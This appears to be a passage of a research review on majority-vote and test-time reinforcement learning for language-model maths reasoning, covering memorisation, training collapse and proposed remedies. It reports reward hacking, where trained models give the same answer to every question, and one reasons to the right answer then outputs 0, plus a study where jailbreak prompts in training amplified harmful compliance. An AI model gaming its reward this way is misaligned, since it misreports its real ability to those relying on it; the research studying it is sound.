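Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to GRPO's limit on the size of an update, which stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by about 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 hits the upper limit at 0.6, but a token at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible. The limit therefore favours tokens that are already likely. Without the limit, random rewards no longer brought reliable gains. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, cites evidence that the effect is too small to explain the gains and treats the question as open.

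### Memorised problems and readable answers

Qwen models may also have memorised many of the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model could do this for any problem on a newer benchmark. If Qwen has memorised the problems, training with almost any reward could make the memorised answers easier for it to retrieve.

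To avoid memorised problems, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic. The model improved steadily with accurate rewards, but rewarding wrong majority answers brought at most small, unstable gains, which faded as the calculations grew longer. This suggests that wrong majorities teach little new mathematics, although the comparison was uneven because the accurate reward gave partial credit for answers close to the right number, while the wrong-majority reward gave credit only for matching the majority answer. Wu and colleagues introduced partial credit because training with all-or-nothing rewards for correct answers was also unstable on these problems.

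They attribute much of Qwen's apparent gain on MATH-500 to the prompt format. The official chat template sharply lowered the untrained model's accuracy, and training mostly restored it to the level the model had reached without the template.

These findings weaken some of Wilson and colleagues' evidence more than the rest. They trained a Qwen3 model and tested it on MATH-500, and Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorisation in Qwen3. Some of the 13 corrected majorities may therefore be memorised answers that became easier to retrieve. At the start of training, a third of the model's samples had no readable answer. These samples get zero reward under both gold labels and majority votes, so the two updates may point in a similar direction partly because both teach the model to finish with a readable answer.

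The gradient comparison is harder to dismiss. The update from a random reward had a cosine near zero with the gold update, while the update from the majority vote was close to the gold update on both Qwen and Llama models. Wilson and colleagues took these measurements before the weights changed, so GRPO's limit on update size had no effect on them. The majority vote therefore gives information that a random reward lacks, although some of that information may concern format. In the conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues recommend rewards unrelated to correctness as a control. A training run with random rewards would have helped Wilson and colleagues separate these explanations for their held-out results.

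### Which models tolerate wrong majorities?

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested realistic wrong labels by replacing some gold labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the labels replaced, models in most settings stayed close to the accuracy they reached with clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% replaced. Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, did worse once half the labels were wrong.

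Cancellation alone does not explain why the models differ. Repetition may contribute, since most of these runs used only 2,048 problems, so a model could train on the same wrong labels many times over hundreds of updates. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama fitted wrong labels in mathematics almost as quickly as correct ones, and that its reasoning often did not support its final answer. They interpret this as memorising answers instead of learning methods that transfer to other problems.

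Extra training before reinforcement learning made a large difference. Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems. With reinforcement learning, the resulting model improved both with 70% wrong labels and with majority-vote rewards, where the standard instruction-tuned version had failed. Qwen models are therefore not the only ones that can tolerate wrong majorities. Memorisation remains a possible explanation, because the added text could have included test problems.

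### When many questions share the same mistake

Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail where the same mistake, such as a widespread misconception, affects many questions. A model that tends to repeat popular beliefs could give the popular wrong answer to hundreds of factual questions. These errors would push the model in the same direction, so larger batches would not cancel them. An agreement threshold might not help, because most samples could give the same wrong answer.

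Social bias could grow in a similar way. Suppose a model compares equally qualified job candidates and, on every question, chooses the one from a certain group 60% of the time. A majority vote over 64 samples would favour that group on about 93% of the questions. Training on the majority answers would turn a moderate preference into a nearly constant one, even though no single comparison has an obviously wrong answer.

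There seem to be no published measurements of how majority-vote training affects common misconceptions or social bias. It could plausibly reinforce them, because models already show such tendencies. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reviews studies that typically found stronger biases in models' output than in their training data or the people who wrote it, but those studies did not test training on votes.

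Shared errors do not always ruin an update. Wilson and colleagues also tested a reward model, which scores answers using preferences learned in training. Its errors were strongly aligned across questions, but its corrected cosine with the gold update was 0.982. The damage depends on the size of the shared error relative to the useful signal, and nobody seems to have measured this for misconceptions or bias.

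*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports safety experiments that mixed jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training, into the AMC questions used for TTRL. Training strengthened whichever response was already dominant. Models that mostly refused became safer, while those that mostly complied became more harmful. In one harmful case, the jailbreak prompts already succeeded 78% of the time before training.

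Refusals increased much more than harmful answers did. Refusals tend to count as the same answer, so they form a clear majority that training can reinforce. The answers the program extracted from harmful responses varied more, which split the vote and weakened the effect. A harmful habit with a short, uniform answer, such as always approving a dangerous request, would not split the vote in this way.

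## When the whole model converges on one answer

Errors from different questions cancel only if they are unrelated. Long majority-vote training can make them strongly related by leading the model to give the same answer to every question. Its samples then all agree, but its accuracy falls to almost zero.

### Full reward for a fixed answer

Shafayat and colleagues saw this happen in their run on the DAPO problems. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the majority-vote reward and the model's KL divergence from the original model jumped. By step 1,200, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the answer 1 to every prompt. One prompt asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5. The correct answer is eight, but the model wrote "espionage" and then the answer 1.

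Because the reward depends only on agreement, a model that always answers 1 earns the full reward on every question, including ones it has never seen. With gold labels, it would be rewarded only where 1 is correct. Shafayat and colleagues call always giving the same answer reward hacking, which means raising the reward without getting better at the task. The small penalty in their run for drifting from the original model did not prevent it.

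A model could also earn full reward by consistently giving a separate answer to each question, but it would have to learn this for thousands of questions individually. Giving the same answer to every question is a single behavior to learn. The DAPO run used 16 questions per step and peaked before the end of its first pass over the data, so the model was still training mostly on new questions, where only a behavior that applied across questions could help. Once all samples agree, the reward no longer provides a training signal, so it cannot undo the collapse.

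A model that has collapsed onto one answer can still work out the correct answer in its reasoning and then not give it. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science problems with majority-vote rewards, and it improved for a while before collapsing after about 500 steps. They show two of its responses from step 846. The reasoning reaches the correct 68.4 grams in a problem about a sucrose solution and the correct formula, τ₀/k, in one about a moment of inertia. Both responses then give 0 as the final answer, and both earn full reward because all the other samples also answered 0. Two responses can't show how much ability the model kept.

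### What brings collapse forward

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* tested whether better settings could prevent collapse. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems, changing one setting at a time. Each step normally used 64 questions, with eight samples per question.

| Setting | Less stable | More stable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling temperature | 0.6 or 0.8 | 1.0; 1.2 lasted longer but peaked lower |
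| Questions per weight update | 1 (collapse within 20 steps) | 64 |
| Samples per question | 32 (within 180 steps) or 16 (within 220) | 8 or fewer (no collapse in one pass) |
| KL penalty | None | 0.005, which delayed collapse by about 40 steps but made training more erratic |

The number of questions per update matters because the model generates all its samples at the start of a step. If each update uses one question, the model changes 64 times while training on samples and votes from an older version of itself.

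When the researchers combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the data. They conclude that settings affect when collapse happens, not whether it does. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one model and one main dataset, but nobody seems to have found settings that avoid collapse indefinitely on a large set of problems.

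Majority voting was among the slower rewards to fail. Rewarding the model for the probability of its whole response made its answers very short, and two rewards for low entropy made it repeat itself.

Shafayat and colleagues compared training on DAPO with training on its easiest third and on MATH, and their results suggested that models collapse sooner on harder problems. They saw a similar contrast in a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, which collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on MATH.

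The starting model matters at least as much. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A 1.5B Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on worked reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout. Larger models weren't safer, since Qwen3-4B collapsed well before Qwen3-1.7B. Among the smaller models that Rahman and colleagues trained on majority votes, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved without later collapsing.

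### How many problems it takes

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports that small training sets were safer. The researchers trained on random subsets of DAPO for 600 steps each, with 32 questions per step, so smaller subsets got more passes.

| Problems | Passes over the data | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Reward rose while accuracy fell |
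| 2,048 | 9 | Same |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Same |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Same |

The three smallest training set sizes were repeated with three random seeds. Training on 32 problems never led to collapse, and training on 512 always did. The larger sizes had one run each.

The threshold in these results is between 128 and 512 problems, but only for this model, this dataset and 600 steps. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 919 AIME problems for ten passes, or about 570 steps, without a collapse. Rahman and colleagues used 1,024 problems for all their majority-vote runs, and some models collapsed while another did not, so using more than 512 problems does not always prevent collapse.

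In the same paper, one pass over 40,000 or 56,000 problems also led to reward hacking, while one pass over 8,000 or 17,000 did not. This comparison is weaker evidence because a pass over a larger set takes more steps, so longer training could explain the difference.

The researchers suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model's behaviour only on those problems, while training on a large set changes it everywhere. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This fits their explanation, but the larger divergence could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

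### Collapse as a test of the starting model

The same researchers define the model collapse step as the step in majority-vote training at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy can fall that low because a collapsed model gets a reward of 1 for every sample, even though nearly every sample is wrong.

Among seven Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, those that collapsed later also gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary training with gold labels. With one question per update, the models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. The number of steps before collapse predicted the gains at least as well as the gap between pass@1 and pass@256 did. It therefore offers a way to choose a model for reinforcement learning with less compute. Running all seven tests took about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for training every model with gold labels.

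With only seven models, whose collapse steps fall into two clusters, the test may do little more than separate weak candidates from strong ones. The paper also says the test needs no gold labels, but measuring reward accuracy requires them. Without them, a trainer would need another sign of collapse, such as a sudden jump in the average vote share.

### Why more problems can make training less stable

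The convergence theorem covers one question at a time, so it can't explain why different questions end up with the same answer. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) proposes that this happens because the questions share weights.

Ding's simplest model has N problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. The score for + on problem i is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here uᵢ affects only problem i, while v affects every problem and could represent a general preference for one answer. The constant λ sets how strongly v acts. If p is the probability of + on a problem, a vote among three samples pushes its score by an average of

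F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

F is positive when + leads and negative when − leads, so the vote strengthens whichever answer is ahead. When all N problems train together, the score for problem i changes at a rate proportional to

F(zᵢ)/N + λ² · (average of F over all problems)

The first term shrinks as N grows because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term does not shrink, because the updates from all the problems add up in v.

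If half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, the average push is zero and v stays still. If sampling noise then moves v slightly towards +, undecided problems that lean towards + push harder and those that lean towards − push less hard, so the imbalance grows. Once a problem's leading answer has a probability above about 79%, the effect reverses and the problem counteracts the shared push.

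The outcome therefore depends on a race. Either the problems become confident in their own answers first, or the shared preference grows large enough to flip those that lean the other way. Adding problems slows their individual progress but not the growth of the shared preference. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems,

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln(F\*/F₀))

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance, F₀ is the strength of the push at the starting confidence, and F\* is its maximum, reached at 79%.

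Ding tested the formula in simulations that included sampling noise. With λ = 0.1, the critical number depended heavily on how split the votes were at the start.

| Starting probability of the leading answer | Critical number of problems |
| --- | --- |
| 54% | 189 |
| 62% | 536 |
| 75% | 8,740 |
| Above 79% | No collapse at any size tested |

At the start, the leading answer was correct on 80% of the problems. In runs well below the critical number, accuracy stayed near 80%. In runs well above it, the reward reached 0.999 and accuracy fell to 50%, because every problem ended with the same answer. Increasing the batch size from 8 to 128 raised the critical number only from 355 to 765.

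On this theory, problems with split votes make a model vulnerable, because only undecided problems amplify a shared preference. That would explain why models collapse sooner on hard datasets and why training on the easiest third of DAPO was safer. The effect of group size fits less well. In Ding's simulations, taking more samples per vote raised the critical number of problems, while Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed sooner with 16 or 32 samples than with eight. These results don't contradict each other, because one is a count of problems and the other a count of steps, but the mismatch remains unexplained.

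Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. The ordinary version collapsed more often with more training problems and with less confident starting models. A second version, designed to cancel any shift common to all inputs, never collapsed. When Ding added a shared preference back, collapse returned, and it was more frequent when the preference was stronger. This is good evidence that shared parameters can cause collapse, at least in a small network.

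The theory is much less reliable as a forecast. Predictions from the Transformer's initial state were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, although they ranked runs by risk well. In one setting where the theory predicted almost no growth in the shared preference, 17 of 42 runs collapsed. One reason is that the theory assumes the links between problems are fixed, but they change during training.

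Ding tried to prevent collapse with a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across each batch. The bonus worked in the simulations. In the Transformer, it stopped the model from always giving the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers followed a pattern unrelated to the task. Varied answers therefore don't prove that a model is solving the task.

Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the theory does not yet explain the threshold between 128 and 512 problems in numbers.

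### When an exploration bonus works

An exploration bonus rewards the model for continuing to give several different answers to a question. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how strong the bonus has to be to prevent collapse. By "collapse" they mean lock-in, where the model settles on one answer to a single question, so their theory covers a different failure from Ding's.

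They find three ranges for the strength of exploration. If it is weak, every stable outcome is close to lock-in. If it is strong, the only stable outcomes are those where several answers keep a meaningful probability. In between, the result depends on the model's initial probabilities for the answers. For a question with ten possible answers and 16 samples per vote, the boundaries are at strengths of about 0.36 and 0.77 for one form of exploration, which pulls all answers towards equal probability. The calculation assumes one leading answer and nine equally likely others.

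Another form adds a bonus of −c·ln(s) to each sample's reward, where s is the share of samples with the same answer. The strength c it needs follows from a group that is almost unanimous. If seven of eight samples agree, each of the seven earns 1 + 0.13c and the odd one out earns 2.08c. The odd one out earns more only if c is above 0.514. For G samples, the threshold is

c = 1/ln(G − 1)

This applies if the trainer adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the trainer adds it afterwards, the bonus has to be about two to three times as strong to stop the model from converging on one answer to a question where its answers initially vary. This is because the division enlarges the voting reward when votes are nearly unanimous, but not a bonus added afterwards.

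Hwang and Hwang tested this by running TTRL with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the initial majority answer was wrong on about half of them. They used eight samples per vote and a bonus of 0.6, just above the threshold. Among the problems that were not close to lock-in at the start, 66% to 79% had locked in after 200 steps without a bonus, depending on the random seed. When the bonus was applied before the division, at most 1.9% had locked in. When it was applied after the division, 62% to 77% had, nearly as many as without a bonus.

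| Measure (%) | Before training | TTRL | TTRL with the bonus before the division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pass@1 | 35.4 | 48.1 | 36.5 |
| pass@32 | – | 56.1 | 71.0 |
| Accuracy when a separate model picks from 32 samples | 60.3 | 52.6 | 56.9 |

The bonus kept more correct answers among the samples but lost nearly all of TTRL's gain in pass@1. The untrained model was better than either trained one for a user with a separate model to pick the best answer. These results come from one small model and a deliberately difficult set of problems.

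A bonus that treats all answers alike also doesn't distinguish a rare correct answer from a rare mistake. On the 7–5–4 question, a bonus of 0.4 is just above the threshold for 16 samples. Each sample with the wrong majority answer, 72, would earn 1.33, each with the correct answer, 84, would earn 0.47, and each with a single-vote answer would earn 1.11. The average is about 1.00, so training would still make 84 less likely, and it would make the four single-vote answers, all wrong, more likely. Hwang and Hwang prove that, for one question with its own separate scores, such a bonus never changes the order of the answers' probabilities under average updates.

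Their theory leaves out shared weights, but one of their experiments shows the effect of sharing them. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter, the model settled on the same letter for most of the questions. This experiment shows the kind of coupling Ding describes in a pretrained language model, but it does not test Ding's formula.

### Early stopping, fixed labels and small test sets

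The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and used their gold labels to track accuracy. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so stopping at the peak on the small set gave close to the best performance on the others. This method still requires some gold labels, and it can only preserve the peak accuracy, which on DAPO was well short of what gold-label training achieved. The jumps in reward and KL divergence can be detected without labels, but they come when accuracy is already falling, so a trainer who relied on them would have to return to an earlier checkpoint. Average accuracy also doesn't show which questions the model has already stopped answering correctly.

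Taking fixed labels from the original model's votes removes the incentive to collapse, because always answering 1 is then rewarded only on questions labeled 1. Shafayat and colleagues found fixed labels more stable than labels updated during training. However, a wrong label stays wrong even as the model improves.

Training on a small test set avoids collapse without any change to the method. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained on 40 AMC problems and held its gains on both AMC and AIME 2024. With the same number of questions per step, training on DAPO led to the usual rise and fall in performance.

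This stability comes largely from lock-in. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 AIME 2024 problems, accuracy stayed high, but by the end the model's sampled answers agreed with each other on nearly every problem. Unanimous votes produce no update, so training had almost stopped before the model could learn to give the same answer to every question. That may be acceptable to a trainer who mainly wants a better model for other problems. It works poorly for someone who needs the answers to those 30 problems, because any that settled on a wrong answer will probably stay wrong.

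## Methods that learn from split votes

Ordinary TTRL trains against a correct answer that loses the vote. On the question with the 7–5–4 split, the majority answer, 72, is wrong, and each sample with the correct answer, 84, gets an advantage of −0.88. Early stopping and fixed labels do not change this, and EVOL-RL's diversity reward only weakens it. Other methods shrink the update on questions with split votes, train against answers that are probably wrong, reweight the votes, reword the question, or use evidence from outside the vote.

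### Shrinking or skipping the update

TTRL-Guard, the method proposed in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, adjusts training on each question according to its flip rate, or how often its majority answer has recently changed. It has three parts:

1. **Reward scaling.** The method multiplies a question's update by 1 minus half its flip rate, with further cuts in a few special cases.
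2. **Minority rewards.** While the flip rate is above 0.3, a losing answer with at least a quarter of the samples earns a small reward. A separate loss based on this reward makes up as much as 30% of the training objective for that question.
3. **Skipped updates.** If the majority answer once changed often but has since averaged more than half the votes over five steps, the method skips the question 70% of the time.

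The paper's abstract describes the scaling as stronger when the flip rate falls, but the formula makes it stronger when the flip rate is high.

Suppose the flip rate on the 7–5–4 question is 0.6, which makes the scaling factor 0.7. The answer 84 qualifies for the minority reward because it has five of 16 votes. If the minority loss has a weight of 0.18 (0.6 times the maximum) and GRPO rescales its rewards in the usual way, the advantage of each correct sample rises from −0.88 to −0.32, and it stays negative even at the maximum weight. TTRL-Guard therefore gives 84 more time to win a vote by chance, but it does not make 84 more likely while 72 is ahead. The skipping rule also doesn't depend on which answer won, so it would slow training on 84 just as much if 84 were ahead.

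The researchers compared TTRL-Guard with TTRL, SCOPE (which weights votes by the model's confidence) and CoVerRL (which trains a verifier alongside the model). The table gives average pass@1 in percent over AMC, MATH-500 and two years of AIME.

| Model | TTRL | CoVerRL | SCOPE | TTRL-Guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.1 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3 | 43.3 | 42.0 | 45.5 |
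| Qwen3-4B | 57.6 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 59.7 |

SCOPE did slightly better than TTRL-Guard on Llama, and the two were nearly tied on Qwen3-4B. TTRL-Guard's clearest lead was on Qwen2.5-7B, but about two thirds of its gain over TTRL on that model came from AIME 2025, where it solved the equivalent of two or three more problems out of 30.

With Llama on MATH-500, the share of problems with a notable drop in accuracy fell from 60.2% under TTRL to 28.0%, and the share that stayed right throughout rose from 2.8% to 32.0%. The share that went from unsolved to solved rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%, so the method mostly preserved the model's existing ability. Because it skips some updates, it also made each step 29% faster on Qwen2.5-7B.

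The method is sensitive to its settings, which is a weakness. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, changing the flip-rate threshold moved accuracy by up to 2.5 points, while the full method gained only one point over TTRL. The researchers warn that settings may need tuning for each dataset, which is hard without gold labels. They recommend the method mainly where the untrained model answers between 30% and 70% of samples correctly.

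### What extra samples can and cannot fix

A smaller update makes sense if the label on a divided question depends partly on chance. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this sampling variation from a wrong underlying majority, where the model's most likely answer is wrong. For questions with two possible answers, they prove that errors from sampling variation shrink exponentially as the number of samples grows, but that more samples do not correct a wrong underlying majority.

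The table shows how often the vote gives a wrong label when the two answers have probabilities of 55% and 45%.

| Samples per vote | Correct answer has 55% | Correct answer has 45% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 35% wrong | 65% wrong |
| 63 | 21% wrong | 79% wrong |
| 255 | 5% wrong | 95% wrong |

Their method, PC-Dr.DPO, addresses only the sampling variation. It draws 32 samples per question and forms eight pairs, each with a preferred solution that matches the pseudo-label and a rejected one that does not. It then gives pair i a weight proportional to

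νᵢ^(1/β), with β = β₀ × vote share

Here νᵢ measures how much the model's preference for the chosen solution in that pair has grown since the start of the current round, and β₀ is a constant. A low vote share makes β small, which concentrates the weight on pairs the model has already learned. Those pairs produce small gradients, so the whole update shrinks. At the start of a round every ν is 0.5 and all pairs have equal weight, so the vote share affects the update only after the first gradient step.

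On the 7–5–4 question, β is 0.44 times its base value. If the pseudo-label is 72, then the correct answer of 84 appears only among the rejected solutions, in five of every nine pairs on average. It still loses probability, but more slowly.

PC-Dr.DPO picks the label by counting votes in the first round. In later rounds, it adds up how much the previous update raised the log-probability of each answer's solutions and picks the answer with the highest total. A minority answer can win, though the rule probably favours whichever answer the last update reinforced. Compared with counting votes in every round, this rule raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 1.2 points on AMC and 1.9 on MATH-500.

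PC-Dr.DPO also stores the model's solutions the first time all samples for a question agree. If a different answer later wins the vote, it discards the new pairs and fine-tunes the model on the stored solutions. Removing this safeguard lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.4% to 56.3%. But if the stored answer is wrong and the later one is right, the safeguard trains the model back toward the wrong answer.

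The researchers report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Of those 24, it beat the best competitor in 18, tied in four, and collapsed along with every other method in two. It led TTRL by 0.3 to 2.4 points on MATH-500. The largest differences were on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, where TTRL cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9% and PC-Dr.DPO raised it to 45.3%. These are scores from the end of training, so avoiding collapse probably accounts for much of the benefit.

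### Training against doubtful answers

When no answer has a convincing lead, a model can still learn from the answers that are probably wrong. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called SCRL. SCRL rewards the top answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. It gives a negative reward to an answer with less than 12.5% of the votes if the solutions leading to it have at least average token entropy. The entropy condition is meant to spare rare answers that the model reached with confidence.

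On the 7–5–4 question, 72 leads by exactly 12.5 points and narrowly misses its reward. Each single-vote answer has 6.25% of the votes and, if its solution was uncertain enough, gets a reward of 0.0625 − 0.125, or −0.0625. Both 72 and 84 get about zero, which is above the average reward. If all four single-vote answers count as uncertain, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of −1.73 and each sample of 72 or 84 an advantage of +0.58. Training therefore raises the probability of the wrong majority answer, 72, as well as the correct minority answer, 84.

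This protection can depend on a single vote. If the split is 8–5–3, the answer 72 passes both thresholds, and the advantage of each correct sample falls to −0.91.

Yan and colleagues compared SCRL with TTRL on five benchmarks, using 64 samples per vote. With Qwen2.5-3B, average accuracy was 34.6% for TTRL and 35.3% for SCRL. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it was 41.4% for TTRL and 49.3% for SCRL. Most of the 7B model's gain came from Minerva, a set of science-based mathematics problems, where TTRL collapsed after peaking at 10.8% and SCRL reached 43.1%. On the other four benchmarks, SCRL led by an average of 1.9 points.

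On the same Minerva problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored four points lower with SCRL than with TTRL. Yan and colleagues suggest that the small model lacked the necessary physics knowledge and wrote equivalent answers in different forms, which scattered the votes so much that SCRL rarely found an answer to reward.

The negative labels were almost always right on AMC, but more than three-quarters of Qwen2.5-3B's samples were wrong before training anyway. Removing the labels still lowered accuracy from 41.5% to 37.7% on AMC and from 8.4% to 1.2% on AIME 2025. Dropping the entropy condition also lowered accuracy on both benchmarks, which suggests that some rare answers should not be labeled negative.

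SCRL narrowed the range of answers less than TTRL did. When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on AIME 2025, its pass@16 on AMC fell from 67.5% to 60.2% with SCRL and to 54.2% with TTRL.

*RESTRAIN* uses every answer as a possible label instead of choosing one. It computes the GRPO update that each answer would produce if it were correct, then averages these updates, giving more weight to answers with more votes. If the weights were exactly proportional to votes, each sample of 72 on the 7–5–4 question would get an advantage of +0.22 and each single-vote answer −0.40. Each sample of the correct answer, 84, would get +0.01, so training would barely affect it. RESTRAIN actually weights answers by a bell-shaped function of vote share, so its values differ, and a curve that favours the leading answer more strongly would make the advantage of 84 negative.

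RESTRAIN has two further rules for weak votes. If the top answer gets fewer than three of 16 votes, the method sets all the rewards to zero and subtracts 1 from every advantage, which pushes the model away from all 16 responses. It also gives each question a fixed weight based on how well the original model's samples agreed.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 DAPO problems and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks.

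| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 38.0 |
| TTRL | 42.2 |
| Majority vote, easy problems only | 42.8 |
| Majority vote, fixed labels | 43.1 |
| RESTRAIN without the penalty for weak votes | 42.1 |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0 |
| Gold labels | 51.4 |

In this experiment, learning from split votes worked much better than filtering them out. The near-tie with gold labels depends on RESTRAIN's unusually high score on a science test. On the four mathematics benchmarks, RESTRAIN averaged 46.1%, compared with 49.0% for gold labels and 40.0% for TTRL.

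The penalty for weak votes produced most of the gain, but it needs careful tuning. Doubling it, or applying it whenever the top answer had fewer than five votes, sharply reduced accuracy. A trainer without gold labels would have no direct way to find the right setting. The penalty also applies to any correct solution in the group, although the group may not contain one when the answers are so scattered.

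### Reweighting the votes

A minority answer can also become the label if its votes count for more. SCOPE, from *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), weights each sample's vote by the model's average confidence over the steps of the solution. Confidence is high when the model concentrates probability on a few next tokens. On the 7–5–4 question, 84 wins if its solutions average more than 1.4 times the confidence of those ending in 72.

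That condition is hard to meet. In the original self-consistency experiments, weighting votes by probability made almost no difference. TTRL-Guard describes SCOPE as relying on an external confidence estimator, but SCOPE's confidence scores come from the model itself, so a systematic mistake can get a high score.

SCOPE's other component can work with smaller differences in confidence. It divides the samples into subgroups and gives each subgroup its own label, chosen by a weighted vote over a random resample of all the answers. If every solution had equal confidence and each resample had 16 answers, the correct answer, 84, would win about a quarter of the time. A correct sample would then have the same chance of earning a reward, whereas under TTRL it would earn no reward. SCOPE chooses the subgroup size automatically, balancing agreement within subgroups against variety between their labels.

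With Qwen3-8B, SCOPE averaged 62.2% accuracy on four benchmarks and TTRL averaged 58.2%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 28.2% for SCOPE and 26.4% for TTRL, although SCOPE scored 1.3 points lower than TTRL on MATH-500. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, label accuracy was 30.7% with SCOPE and 25.4% with TTRL.

SR-TTRL ignores vote counts. In *Beyond Majority Voting* (a different paper with the same short title), Wu, Tan and colleagues have the model pick one solution for each distinct answer, summarise it, and judge which is most plausible. On the 7–5–4 question, the model would consider the correct answer on equal terms with five wrong ones. If it chose the correct answer, each correct sample would get an advantage of +1.48. If it chose a single-vote answer, that one sample would get +3.87. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B reached 55.8% with SR-TTRL, 9.1 points more than with TTRL. But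 the same model writes and judges the solutions, so it may judge the same faulty reasoning plausible.

### Asking the question another way

If a wrong answer depends on a misleading phrase, rewording the question may remove it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Harmony*, assume that a correct answer keeps about the same probability under any faithful paraphrase, while the probabilities of wrong answers change. Their model answers the original question 16 times. It then writes paraphrases and solves them, giving 16 more answers. The pseudo-label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares:

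2·p₀·p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

An answer that is common in only one version scores poorly. An answer with 10 votes in one version and none in the other has a harmonic mean of zero, so it scores lower than an answer with four votes in each.

Suppose the paraphrases of the 7–5–4 question produce three votes for 72 and five for 84. Adding the counts gives a tie at ten votes each, but the harmonic mean is higher for 84, at 0.31 to 0.26. Each correct sample of the original question then gets an advantage of +1.48. If 72 received four votes instead, it would win under either rule. For this question, the new phrasing matters more than the way of combining the votes. The paper's own test also suggests this, since replacing the harmonic mean with majority voting lowered MATH-500 scores by only 1.2 points for Qwen3-4B and 0.8 for Qwen3-8B.

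One part of the reward may work against the method's purpose. The paper describes this part as encouraging meaningfully different paraphrases, but the formula reduces the reward when the answers to the two versions differ. The model could therefore learn to write paraphrases that preserve its mistakes.

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses paraphrases differently. In its first version, Co-rewarding-I, each question is reworded by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The majority answer to the paraphrase becomes the label for the original question, and the majority answer to the original becomes the label for the paraphrase. If 84 wins the vote on the paraphrase, the correct samples for the original question get +1.48. But 72 still wins the vote on the original, so training also rewards 72 on the paraphrase, and the two updates oppose each other.

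Much of the benefit may come from training on more questions. After training on MATH, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 58.6% over four mathematics benchmarks with ordinary majority voting, 59.8% when the paraphrases were added as separate questions, and 60.3% with Co-rewarding-I. Swapping the labels accounted for about a third of the improvement.

Co-rewarding-I still collapsed on the DAPO problems, but a second version, Co-rewarding-II, was stable. It takes the vote from a teacher, a copy of the model whose weights slowly follow those of the model being trained. With Qwen3-4B-Base trained on DAPO, the average over the same four benchmarks was 46.9% with majority voting, 51.0% with Co-rewarding-I, 58.1% with Co-rewarding-II and 60.6% with gold labels. A slow teacher makes it harder for the model to change its answers and its labels together. But the label will still be 72 as long as the teacher also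 answers 72 more often than 84.

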